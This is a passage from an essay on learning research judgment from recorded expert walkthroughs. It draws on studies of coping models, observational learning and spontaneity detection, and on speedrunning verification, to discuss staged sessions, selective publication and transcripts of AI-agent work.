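If seeing only success is misleading, a recording with visible mistakes might teach more. The best-known evidence comes from *Peer-Model Attributes and Children's Achievement Behaviors* (Schunk, Hanson and Cox, 1987). The researchers chose 80 children, mostly aged 9 to 12, who were behind in mathematics and whose teachers thought they could solve no more than a tenth of a set of fraction problems. The children watched a 45-minute video in which a teacher explained how to add and subtract fractions and a child of about their age worked through examples at the board.

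In one version, the child on screen got everything right and said things like "I'm good at these". In the other, the child at first hesitated, made mistakes such as 1/4 + 2/4 = 3/8, and said the problems were tough, but gradually came to work as well and as confidently as the first child. Psychologists call the first child a mastery model and the second a coping model.

All 80 children then had six 40-minute training sessions. Those who had watched the struggling child solved an average of 13.8 of 31 problems, compared with 8.6 for those who had watched the child who worked smoothly. They were also more confident (86 out of 100, compared with 71) and saw themselves as more similar to the child in the video. Whether that child was a boy or a girl made no difference.

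This is a very large effect for one video followed by four hours of practice, and the mistakes may not have caused all of it. Whenever the struggling child went wrong, the teacher gave a hint, such as asking what to do when the denominators are the same, so viewers of that version got extra instruction on errors they were likely to make. A mistake in a walkthrough, such as Nanda's with the learning rate, may help viewers much less if nobody explains it.

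In a second experiment, Schunk and colleagues showed some children one performer and others three. Children who watched one smooth performer did worse than those who watched three smooth performers, one struggler or three strugglers. The researchers had expected children to discount a single success more easily than several. If the same is true of adults, newcomers to interpretability would benefit from recordings by several researchers, but at present they have mostly Nanda's.

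Watching someone struggle hasn't always helped learners. In 1985 Schunk and Hanson ran a similar comparison using subtraction and found no difference in skill, confidence or how similar the children felt to the performer. They thought this was because the children had already managed easier subtraction and assumed they could learn the rest. In 1989 they tried again with children of mostly average ability. Watching a child who struggled and voiced doubts made these children more confident that they could learn, but it didn't improve their test scores. Schunk and Hanson suspected that the viewers had judged themselves more able than the child on screen.

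In 2002 Barry Zimmerman and Anastasia Kitsantas found that college students also learned a writing technique better by watching someone gradually improve at it than by watching someone who had already mastered it. They and Timothy Cleary had earlier reported a similar advantage for girls learning to throw darts.

Schunk and colleagues count higher confidence as a benefit, while Kardas and O'Brien treat it as an error. The difference is largely in when confidence was measured. The children in the fractions experiment reported theirs after four hours of practice, when they had good reason for it, and people who believe they can learn something tend to persist. The people who predicted their darts scores had not practiced at all. Premature confidence from a walkthrough might not harm, and might even help, a newcomer who starts a project the next day, but it would do more harm to one who decides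 that another ten hours of video will be enough preparation.

### Matching the performer to the viewer

Schunk's results suggest that the best person to watch depends on the learner. In *What Observational Learning Entails*, Braaksma, Rijlaarsdam and colleagues studied what pupils do as they watch others write. The same Dutch team tested directly whether weaker and stronger pupils should watch differently.

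The experiment involved 214 pupils, about 14 years old, who were learning to turn a diagram of an argument into a short text. Some practised by writing. The others watched pairs of people think aloud as they did the same exercises, one more competently than the other. Half of these viewers had to say which writer did worse and why, and the other half which did better and why. The researchers measured the pupils' verbal ability beforehand, then ran two lessons, each followed by a test.

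| | Worked best for pupils of low ability | Worked best for pupils of high ability |
|---|---|---|
| First lesson, when the task was new | Explaining what the weaker writer did wrong | Writing, or explaining what the better writer did well |
| Second lesson, when it was familiar | Writing, or explaining what the weaker writer did wrong | Explaining what the better writer did well |

For pupils of average ability, the three methods worked about equally well. The researchers think weaker pupils find it easier to recognise faults than to say what makes a text good, and that beginners who have to write may have little attention left for learning how to do it. By the second lesson, the weaker pupils had some idea of what they were aiming for and gained as much from writing as from watching. This change is the most direct evidence here that the best kind of example changes as people gain skill,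 though the study covered only two lessons.

The result is also less secure than might be expected from a sample of 214 pupils, because the researchers assigned nine whole classes to the three methods but analysed the pupils as if each had been assigned separately. A few lively or badly behaved classes could have produced some of the pattern.

If the result applies to research, a complete beginner should look for mistakes in a recording by someone slightly ahead of them, and move on to experts later. But the Dutch pupils could also see a better writer attempt the same exercise. Someone who watches only a struggling student may not recognise the mistakes, or may copy them. A pair of recordings of a student and an experienced researcher tackling the same small problem would be closer to what the pupils saw, but alignment researchers don't seem to have published one.

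### Judging and explaining while watching

Besides watching, the Dutch pupils always had to judge a performance and give a reason. In a separate analysis of 84 pupils, the same team found that those who correctly judged which performer did better or worse later presented their own written arguments more clearly. So did those who gave correct reasons based on the performer's text. The effect of the reasons was small, accounting for 3.7 per cent of the variation in scores. The researchers allowed for pupils' scores on an earlier test, but careful pupils might still have both given better reasons and written better.

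The pupils commented on how the performer had worked in fewer than a fifth of their explanations. Those comments had no measurable effect on later writing, but with so few of them, an effect would have been hard to detect. *Argumentatieve Teksten Leren Schrijven en Lezen Door Observeren*, a Dutch article on similar lessons, reports that good writers prompted more comments about process than weak writers did. Pupils also said more about process when they watched people read than when they watched them write. A beginner might therefore find a weaker performer easier to judge but notice more about working methods when watching a better one.

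Both findings matter for walkthroughs because a viewer who wants to learn judgment has to attend to how the researcher works. Without prompting, viewers may talk mostly about what a plot showed. They would probably need a specific question, such as why the researcher chose that plot.

Watching did change how pupils worked in another of the team's experiments. Fifty-two pupils learned either by watching or by writing, then thought aloud as they wrote new texts. Those who had learned by writing started writing sooner, while those who had watched spent more of the early part of the session working out what the task required and analysing the material, and did more of their writing later. The pupils who had watched also planned more throughout. Schoenfeld's mathematician differed from the students in much the same way.

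There are two possible explanations for why these pupils adopted what they watched, while the San Diego students noticed their instructor's habits but didn't adopt them. The pupils had to evaluate what they watched, which would make it harder to stop paying attention. Their exercises were also short and closely resembled the test, whereas the San Diego students had to apply what they saw to different programs over a whole term. If the second explanation is right, a viewer who watches Nanda study token order might do better on the next small transformer problem without getting better at choosing a research question.

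None of these experiments asked viewers to predict the performer's next step. There is also little evidence about trying a task before watching it. In the trial of clinical skills, a second study compared people who watched the video before studying alone with people who watched it afterward, and both groups averaged 16.5 points. Studying isn't the same as attempting the task, but the result doesn't support the idea that viewers must work on a problem first to benefit from a video.

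### Pausing before each experiment

Suppose a newcomer watches Nanda's first session and pauses it before each experiment, as Riggs's group did, but writes down what she would do. When the network's loss starts jumping back up, she pauses and writes that she would spend ten minutes plotting the learning rate, which she expects to rise for a hundred steps and then level off.

Nanda apparently never finds the cause. Her choice was better than his, because the plot would have shown the learning rate climbing when it should have levelled off. If she scores herself only by whether she agreed with him, she will mark her choice as wrong. But Nanda published the notebook, so she can make the plot herself and find out. She can learn how he works by comparing her choice with his, but she needs the result of the experiment to know whether either choice was good.

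The experiments support one part of this exercise fairly well. People who have only watched a task tend to think it is easier than it is, and contact with the task corrects them. The newcomer will at least discover how often she has no idea what to do next, which is hard to notice while the video keeps showing her. But Kardas and O'Brien's visitors held the pins, and Wald and O'Brien's judges made a drawing, so it is a guess whether just writing down a choice would have the same effect. Running the experiment herself would be more likely to work, at least when it takes only a few minutes.

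The evidence is weaker for the next step, in which she explains why the expert's choice was better or worse than hers. The Dutch pupils who gave good reasons did slightly better later, but they were judging short texts with clear faults. A research decision may have several good answers, and the expert may never say why he chose his, so she can learn very little from one disagreement with Nanda. After 20 pauses, though, she might see that she nearly always proposes a larger experiment than he does, or that she keeps investigating after he has moved on. No experiment has shown that noticing such a pattern would change her next project.

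How she uses the pauses should probably depend on what she already knows. Someone who has never trained a network may have nothing to write at the first few pauses, and could start by explaining mistakes that other viewers have found. As she improves, she can make her own choices and later replace some of the watching with small projects. The Dutch lessons give some support for changing the exercise this way, but they don't show when a researcher should make the change.

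Pausing twenty times for three minutes each would also add an hour to the time it takes to watch a recording that lasts an hour and 38 minutes. The San Diego exercises added no measurable benefit to regular practice, so a newcomer who is already running her own experiment may be better off using that hour to work on it.

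## How to tell a genuine working session from a staged one

A newcomer who pauses Nanda's recording to compare her choices with his assumes that he works much the same way when he isn't recording. A recording can differ from ordinary work because the researcher chose an unusually easy problem, rehearsed the solution, edited the video, published only the sessions that went well, or behaved differently because people were watching. Researchers can do any of these without meaning to deceive anyone.

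An uncut video rules out only editing. The expert could have solved the problem on Monday, deleted the notebook and recorded a fresh attempt on Tuesday. She could also have chosen the problem because she expected it to take an hour, and released only the best of five recordings.

Cuts don't prove that a session was staged. One streamer interviewed for *Towards Supporting Programming Education at Scale via Live Streaming* reported accidentally showing a password or similar secret about once every six hours of screen time. A researcher who works with private data might have to cut a recording just to keep that data from being shown.

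### What Nanda disclosed

When Nanda published his first real-time recording, he told viewers about two of the five departures. He had chosen a toy question because it would make a good example to record, and he wouldn't have published the session if it had been "TOO much of a mess". Viewers therefore knew that the problem was easier than most research problems and that they might never see his worst sessions.

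There is also decent evidence that he hadn't rehearsed. He spent 15 minutes on loss spikes, apparently without finding the cause, and he published the notebook with the mistake still in it. He also hadn't heard of the paper that had already answered much of his question. A presenter who plants a mistake, as one of the live-coding lecturers did, would normally find it on camera, since the point is to show the fix.

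His disclosure doesn't cover how the recording changed his behaviour, and he may not know. He might have explained more, worked more slowly or given up on the spikes sooner than he would have in private.

### What happens when researchers publish only their successes

An invented example shows how much selective publication can mislead. A researcher records 20 sessions, each on a different small question, and succeeds in six. In ten of the 20, nothing works during the first hour. She carries on each time, but only two of those ten succeed. She publishes all six successes and two of the 14 failures, one of which had a bad first hour.

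| | Successes among all recorded sessions | Successes among published sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 6 of 20 (30%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Sessions with a bad first hour | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |

Viewers would think she succeeds three times out of four, when she fails more than twice as often as she succeeds. The second row matters more for anyone trying to learn when to give up. A viewer who has had a bad first hour would expect persistence to work two times in three, when for this researcher it works one time in five. Viewers would be misled even if every video she published were unrehearsed and uncut.

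More generally, suppose that a fraction p of sessions succeed, and that the researcher publishes a fraction s of the successes and f of the failures. The success rate among published sessions is then

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

In the example, p is 0.3, s is 1 and f is 1/7, so viewers see a success rate of 75 per cent. A rule like Nanda's, which excludes only the worst messes, would distort that rate less. If it excluded half of the failures, viewers would see a success rate of 46 per cent instead of the true 30 per cent.

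Viewers can't correct for this unless they know what is missing. At the time of his 2023 interview, Nanda had published about seven of his 23 recorded hours. Even if viewers counted every published hour as a success, the successful share of all 23 hours could be anywhere from about 30 to 100 per cent. He didn't say the unreleased sessions had gone badly, and he may just not have got round to publishing them.

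### Whether people can detect a performance

Viewers might hope to notice when a researcher is only pretending not to know what comes next. In *The perception of musical spontaneity in improvised and imitated jazz performances*, Engel and Keller (2011) tested a similar ability in musicians. Five pianists improvised melodies over unfamiliar backing tracks. Weeks later, they learned to imitate one another's improvisations from written copies and the original recordings, with unlimited practice and as many takes as they needed to be satisfied. Twenty-two jazz musicians then listened to 84 ten-second clips, half of them improvised, and judged which were which.

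The listeners were right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, a difference of about four clips out of 84. The best listeners reached 60 to 65 per cent, while four of the 22 scored below 50. Those who spent more time playing jazz piano in groups tended to be more accurate.

The improvised clips varied more in loudness, perhaps because the pianists were less certain what they would play next. Listeners tended to judge that a clip was improvised when its loudness and timing were irregular. They were using a real cue, but did only slightly better than chance.

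A rehearsed walkthrough is a bit like these imitations, because the researcher is reproducing something that was once spontaneous. Viewers of a walkthrough have the advantage of watching for hours and seeing what the researcher types. But the musicians knew that some clips were imitations and had practised on examples with feedback, whereas someone watching a research video may not be looking for signs of rehearsal. The audience in *Brain oscillation recordings of the audience in a live concert-like setting* rated improvised versions of two pieces as more improvisatory than the regular versions, but it could compare both versions, while someone watching a walkthrough has only one.

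People are better at telling whether someone is reading aloud. In *On the Perceptual Classification of Spontaneous and Read Speech*, Blaauw (1995) had speakers read transcripts of their own fluent remarks from an interview and from spoken instructions for assembling a cardboard house front. Listeners correctly classified 79 per cent of the interview clips and 77 per cent of the instruction clips as spontaneous or read, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

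The spontaneous interview was faster and varied less in pitch than its read version, while the spontaneous instructions were slower and varied more than theirs. Blaauw concluded that listeners recognise the typical sound of reading and judge any other speech to be spontaneous. If so, they would notice when a researcher is reading from a script, but probably not when one has rehearsed the experiments and is improvising the words.

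Other studies disagree about how hard it is to tell read speech from spontaneous speech. *The recognition of read and spontaneous speech in local vernacular* (Dellwo, Leemann and Kolly, 2015) found that 26 speakers of Zurich German scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Calibrating the detection of spontaneous speech* (2013) found that listeners could pick the spontaneous sentence out of a pair, but not when they heard only two words of it. *Listeners' discrimination of read and spontaneous speech* (Morris-Haynes, White and Mattys, 2016) found that listeners did no better than chance on sentences with identical wording.

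Morris-Haynes and colleagues also had some listeners first do the task that had produced the spontaneous speech, working with a partner on a map. These listeners did significantly better. If the same is true of research, people who have done similar experiments will be better at spotting a staged session than the newcomers who rely on walkthroughs most.

Pretending to be puzzled is closer to acting than to reading. *Encoding Conditions Affect Recognition of Vocally Expressed Emotions Across Cultures* reports that listeners in Germany, Romania and Indonesia correctly judged whether emotional speech was genuine or acted 59 per cent of the time. They recognised 68 per cent of the genuine clips but only 50 per cent of the acted ones, because they had a strong bias towards answering "authentic". Viewers with the same bias would accept about half of staged confusion as real.

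Staging a convincing session may not require acting training. Jürgens, Grass and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Acting Experience on Emotion Expression and Recognition in Voice*, had professional actors and untrained people re-enact remarks from radio interviews, repeating them as often as they liked and choosing their best attempt. They concluded that the professionals' versions were no better suited to research on emotion than the untrained people's. The clips averaged less than two seconds, so they are much weaker evidence about an hour-long performance. *The Mirror to Our Soul* reviews a few earlier comparisons of genuine and acted speech. In one, 78 per cent of listeners did better than chance at telling them apart when they heard the clips in pairs. In others, listeners couldn't tell the difference.

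None of these experiments tested a researcher who knew the answer and pretended not to. Pretending for several hours might be difficult, but viewers would be unwise to trust their impression that someone is genuinely lost.

### Checks that viewers can make

Evidence from outside the performance is more useful. The table lists six checks and shows which of the five departures each can help rule out.

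| Check | Easy problem | Rehearsal | Editing | Selective publication | Effect of an audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live broadcast | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Problem set by someone else | Mostly | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Predictions stated before results | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Notebook execution order | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Commit history | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
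| Log of abandoned sessions | No | No | No | Yes | No |

A live broadcast prevents the researcher from cutting anything before viewers see it. If the researcher announces the session in advance, people will also know that it took place, even if the recording later disappears. But the researcher could have rehearsed, and a broadcast presented as live may be a recording. According to PC Gamer's *Speedrunner banned from charity event after faking world-record Metal Gear run*, a player called Mekarazium presented a pre-recorded video as a live record attempt at a 2022 charity event. The organisers found out when he confessed days later.

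Unexpected requests from viewers can make a rehearsed stream much harder to pass off as genuine, because the researcher can't prepare for all of them. In one stream that Drosos and Guo analysed, a viewer asked about a command that a data scientist had just used, and the data scientist made up an example on the spot to explain it. Someone watching a research stream could ask to see the experiment with one more layer or a different random seed.

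If someone else sets the problem, the researcher didn't choose it for being easy and probably hadn't already solved it. A dishonest researcher could arrange the question with a friend, but it's more likely that an honest one would receive 50 suggestions and pick the one that looked most manageable. Viewers also no longer see the researcher choose a question, which is part of research judgment. People who set problems often know that a solution exists, and the researcher can take this as a hint to keep going.

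Predictions stated before each result show what the researcher expected at the time, so viewers don't have to rely on an explanation made up afterwards. Someone who has rehearsed could fake a few wrong predictions, but doing so over 30 plots would be hard, because each new experiment would have to make sense to someone who believed them. A researcher who is right about nearly every plot may be very good, may have chosen an easy problem, or may have seen the plots before.

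Another clue is the numbering in Jupyter, a notebook program widely used in machine learning, which numbers each block of code in the order the researcher ran it. If one block is number 14 and the next is number 37, the researcher ran code 22 times in between, and may have changed or deleted some of it since. Viewers can compare those gaps with the video. But a notebook numbered 1, 2, 3 isn't suspicious, because careful researchers often restart a notebook and run it from the top before sharing it. The numbers are also ordinary text in the file, so anyone can change them.

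A commit history is a series of dated snapshots of the code, usually made with the program Git. It can show that the researcher had working code a week before the supposed first attempt, or that the video leaves out an approach that took an afternoon. Each snapshot's identifier depends on its contents and on the snapshot before it, so changing an old snapshot changes its identifier and all the later ones, and anyone who already had a copy would notice. Until someone else has a copy, though, the researcher can rewrite the whole history and choose the dates. A history is much stronger evidence if the researcher uploads each snapshot to a public site while working.

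A log of abandoned sessions is the only one of these checks that deals directly with selective publication. Each entry could be as short as a date, a question and a sentence about why the researcher stopped. The easiest way to fake the log is to leave sessions out, but announcing each session before it starts makes that harder. Nanda's method of inviting people to a video call would help, because his guests would know about any session that was never published.

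No single recording can show how much the audience changed the researcher's behaviour, because viewers would need to compare it with unrecorded work. If the commit history showed that a researcher usually spends two days on an approach before dropping it, but on camera she drops one after 20 minutes, the audience might be the reason. Matuschak noticed this pressure in himself, but few viewers would have enough information to notice it in someone else.

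### How speedrunners catch cheats

Speedrunners, who try to finish video games as fast as possible, have much more experience verifying recordings. Their most common form of cheating is splicing, in which a player records each difficult part many times and joins the best attempts together. *Tracer* (Yoo and Kim, 2025) describes how volunteer moderators look for jumps in the picture, breaks in the background noise, and button sounds that don't match the game. Many communities also require a camera pointed at the player's face or hands.

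Some fakes have been careless. Mekarazium scratched his head while the character he was supposedly controlling kept moving on screen. Another player, who claimed to be blindfolded, sat in a suspicious position near a second monitor that viewers couldn't see. Even so, Yoo and Kim call verification slow and inconsistent, and report that some frauds lasted for years.

Tirmazi (2025), in *All Proof of Work But No Proof of Play*, looked for a mathematically secure way to verify recordings of gameplay. If a company runs the game on its own server, the server can digitally sign every frame it sends to the player, so a forger who changed or rearranged the frames would also have to forge a signature. But a viewer can't tell from the signatures whether a person pressed the buttons live or a program sent inputs prepared in advance. For games that run on the player's own computer, where the player controls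 everything, Tirmazi found no secure method.

In one experiment, Tirmazi logged the keystrokes from an honest run in which the player first went the wrong way and then turned back. After deleting the wrong steps and the return, Tirmazi couldn't distinguish the edited log from that of a second honest run in which the player had gone the right way from the start. Research recordings have a very similar problem. If a researcher removes the dead ends from a notebook, the result looks like the work of someone who never took them.

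Statistics can sometimes expose cheating that isn't visible in a video. In 2020, moderators investigated a Minecraft player called Dream, who seemed too lucky. Dot Esports reports that in a sample of his livestreams, 42 of 262 trades produced an item he needed, and 211 of 305 defeated enemies dropped another. Tirmazi cites the moderators' calculation that the probability of such luck was no more than about one in 7.5 trillion. Dream later admitted that he had used a modified game, though he said he hadn't known it at the time.

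The Minecraft Speedrunning Team's *Dream Investigation Results* (2020) corrected for two biases that also affect research recordings. One came from choosing which streams to count. The other was optional stopping, which can make a record look luckier because the player stops after a success. The investigation worked because the game's code fixes the true odds. Nobody knows how often an experiment ought to succeed, so viewers can't use the same method to show that a researcher's record is too good.

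Speedrunning leaderboards also rank a player's best run, whereas a viewer trying to learn research judgment wants to see a typical session. Players can practise a route thousands of times and discard every failed attempt. Of the five departures, the rules prohibit only editing, and they allow even a spliced run if the player labels it as one. Speedrunning communities have had no reason to develop a test for whether a session is typical.

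Researchers probably have less reason to forge a video, since a walkthrough doesn't usually bring prize money or a world record, but they have plenty of reasons to tidy one up. Viewers should therefore worry more about what the researcher chose not to record or release than about fake footage.

### Transcripts of work with AI

Researchers who use AI agents create a written record as they work, because they give their instructions as text. They can publish that record afterwards with Willison's tool for extracting transcripts from Claude Code. The transcript is in some ways better than a video, because readers can search it for every error message or change of plan, and read what several agents did at the same time.

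A complete transcript is a good record of what an agent did, but weaker evidence of how the researcher reached the result. The researcher can edit the text before publishing it, but even an unedited transcript can mislead. Suppose she spends an afternoon finding an instruction that works, then opens a new session and gives that instruction first. The second transcript leaves out the afternoon's failed attempts, even though she didn't edit it.

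The company that runs the AI model could sign each exchange, much as Tirmazi's game server signs each picture. Readers would then know that the researcher hadn't changed the words, but not how many earlier sessions there had been. Publishing every session on a project, including abandoned ones, would be more informative than proving that one is authentic.

Even a complete set of the researcher's instructions to the agent wouldn't explain a 40-minute gap between two of them. She might have been reading a paper, checking the results by hand or eating lunch. If she writes "try something simpler", readers learn what she decided but not which result worried her. The agent may explain its own choices at length, but its explanations don't show why she accepted those choices.

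Transcripts could be especially useful for failed runs. With a dated transcript of the 45 minutes that Tao's agent spent producing nothing, viewers could look for the first sign of trouble and decide what they would have done. A video of Tao reading the same output would also show what he noticed, so it would be best to have both.

### The case for a polished demonstration

It may not matter whether a session is genuine if the viewer only wants to learn a technique. Someone learning activation patching needs a clear example and a good explanation, and a presenter who has done it ten times can probably provide both. Engel and Keller's jazz recordings give a rough idea of what rehearsal removes. The practised imitations varied less in loudness than the improvisations but had the same melodies, apart from a few ornaments, so a student who only wanted to learn the tune could have used either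 version.

A staged mistake could teach more than a real one. Nanda seems never to have found his learning-rate error, so his video can't show how to find it. A presenter who had planted the same error could have plotted the learning rate, seen it rise without limit and explained which clue led them to plot it. The children who learned more from watching someone struggle with fractions also had a teacher on screen who helped correct the mistakes.

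A presenter who has planted an error knows which clue to follow. She won't spend half an hour on a plausible clue that leads nowhere, or have to decide whether the error is worth finding. She can demonstrate a method of debugging, but not giving up at a sensible time, because she knows she will soon reach the error. A newcomer who watches many staged searches may also conclude that her own failures are unusual and that she is bad at research.

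Polished videos also take more work to make. Half of the 14 streamers interviewed for *Towards Supporting Programming Education at Scale via Live Streaming* complained that recorded videos were slow or difficult to produce. One described prepared content as a performance they could reshoot, whereas their streams were more casual. Researchers might publish even fewer walkthroughs if viewers expected every one to be polished, or if they demanded public commit histories and logs for every casual recording.

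As a reasonable compromise, the researcher could add a short label saying how she chose the problem, whether she had tried it before, what she cut and how many other sessions she hasn't released. Viewers could then treat a rehearsed session as a tutorial, which may be what they need. The label would help less with selective publication. If viewers knew she had 12 unreleased failures, they would judge her success rate more realistically, but they still couldn't see what she tried in those sessions or when she decided to stop.
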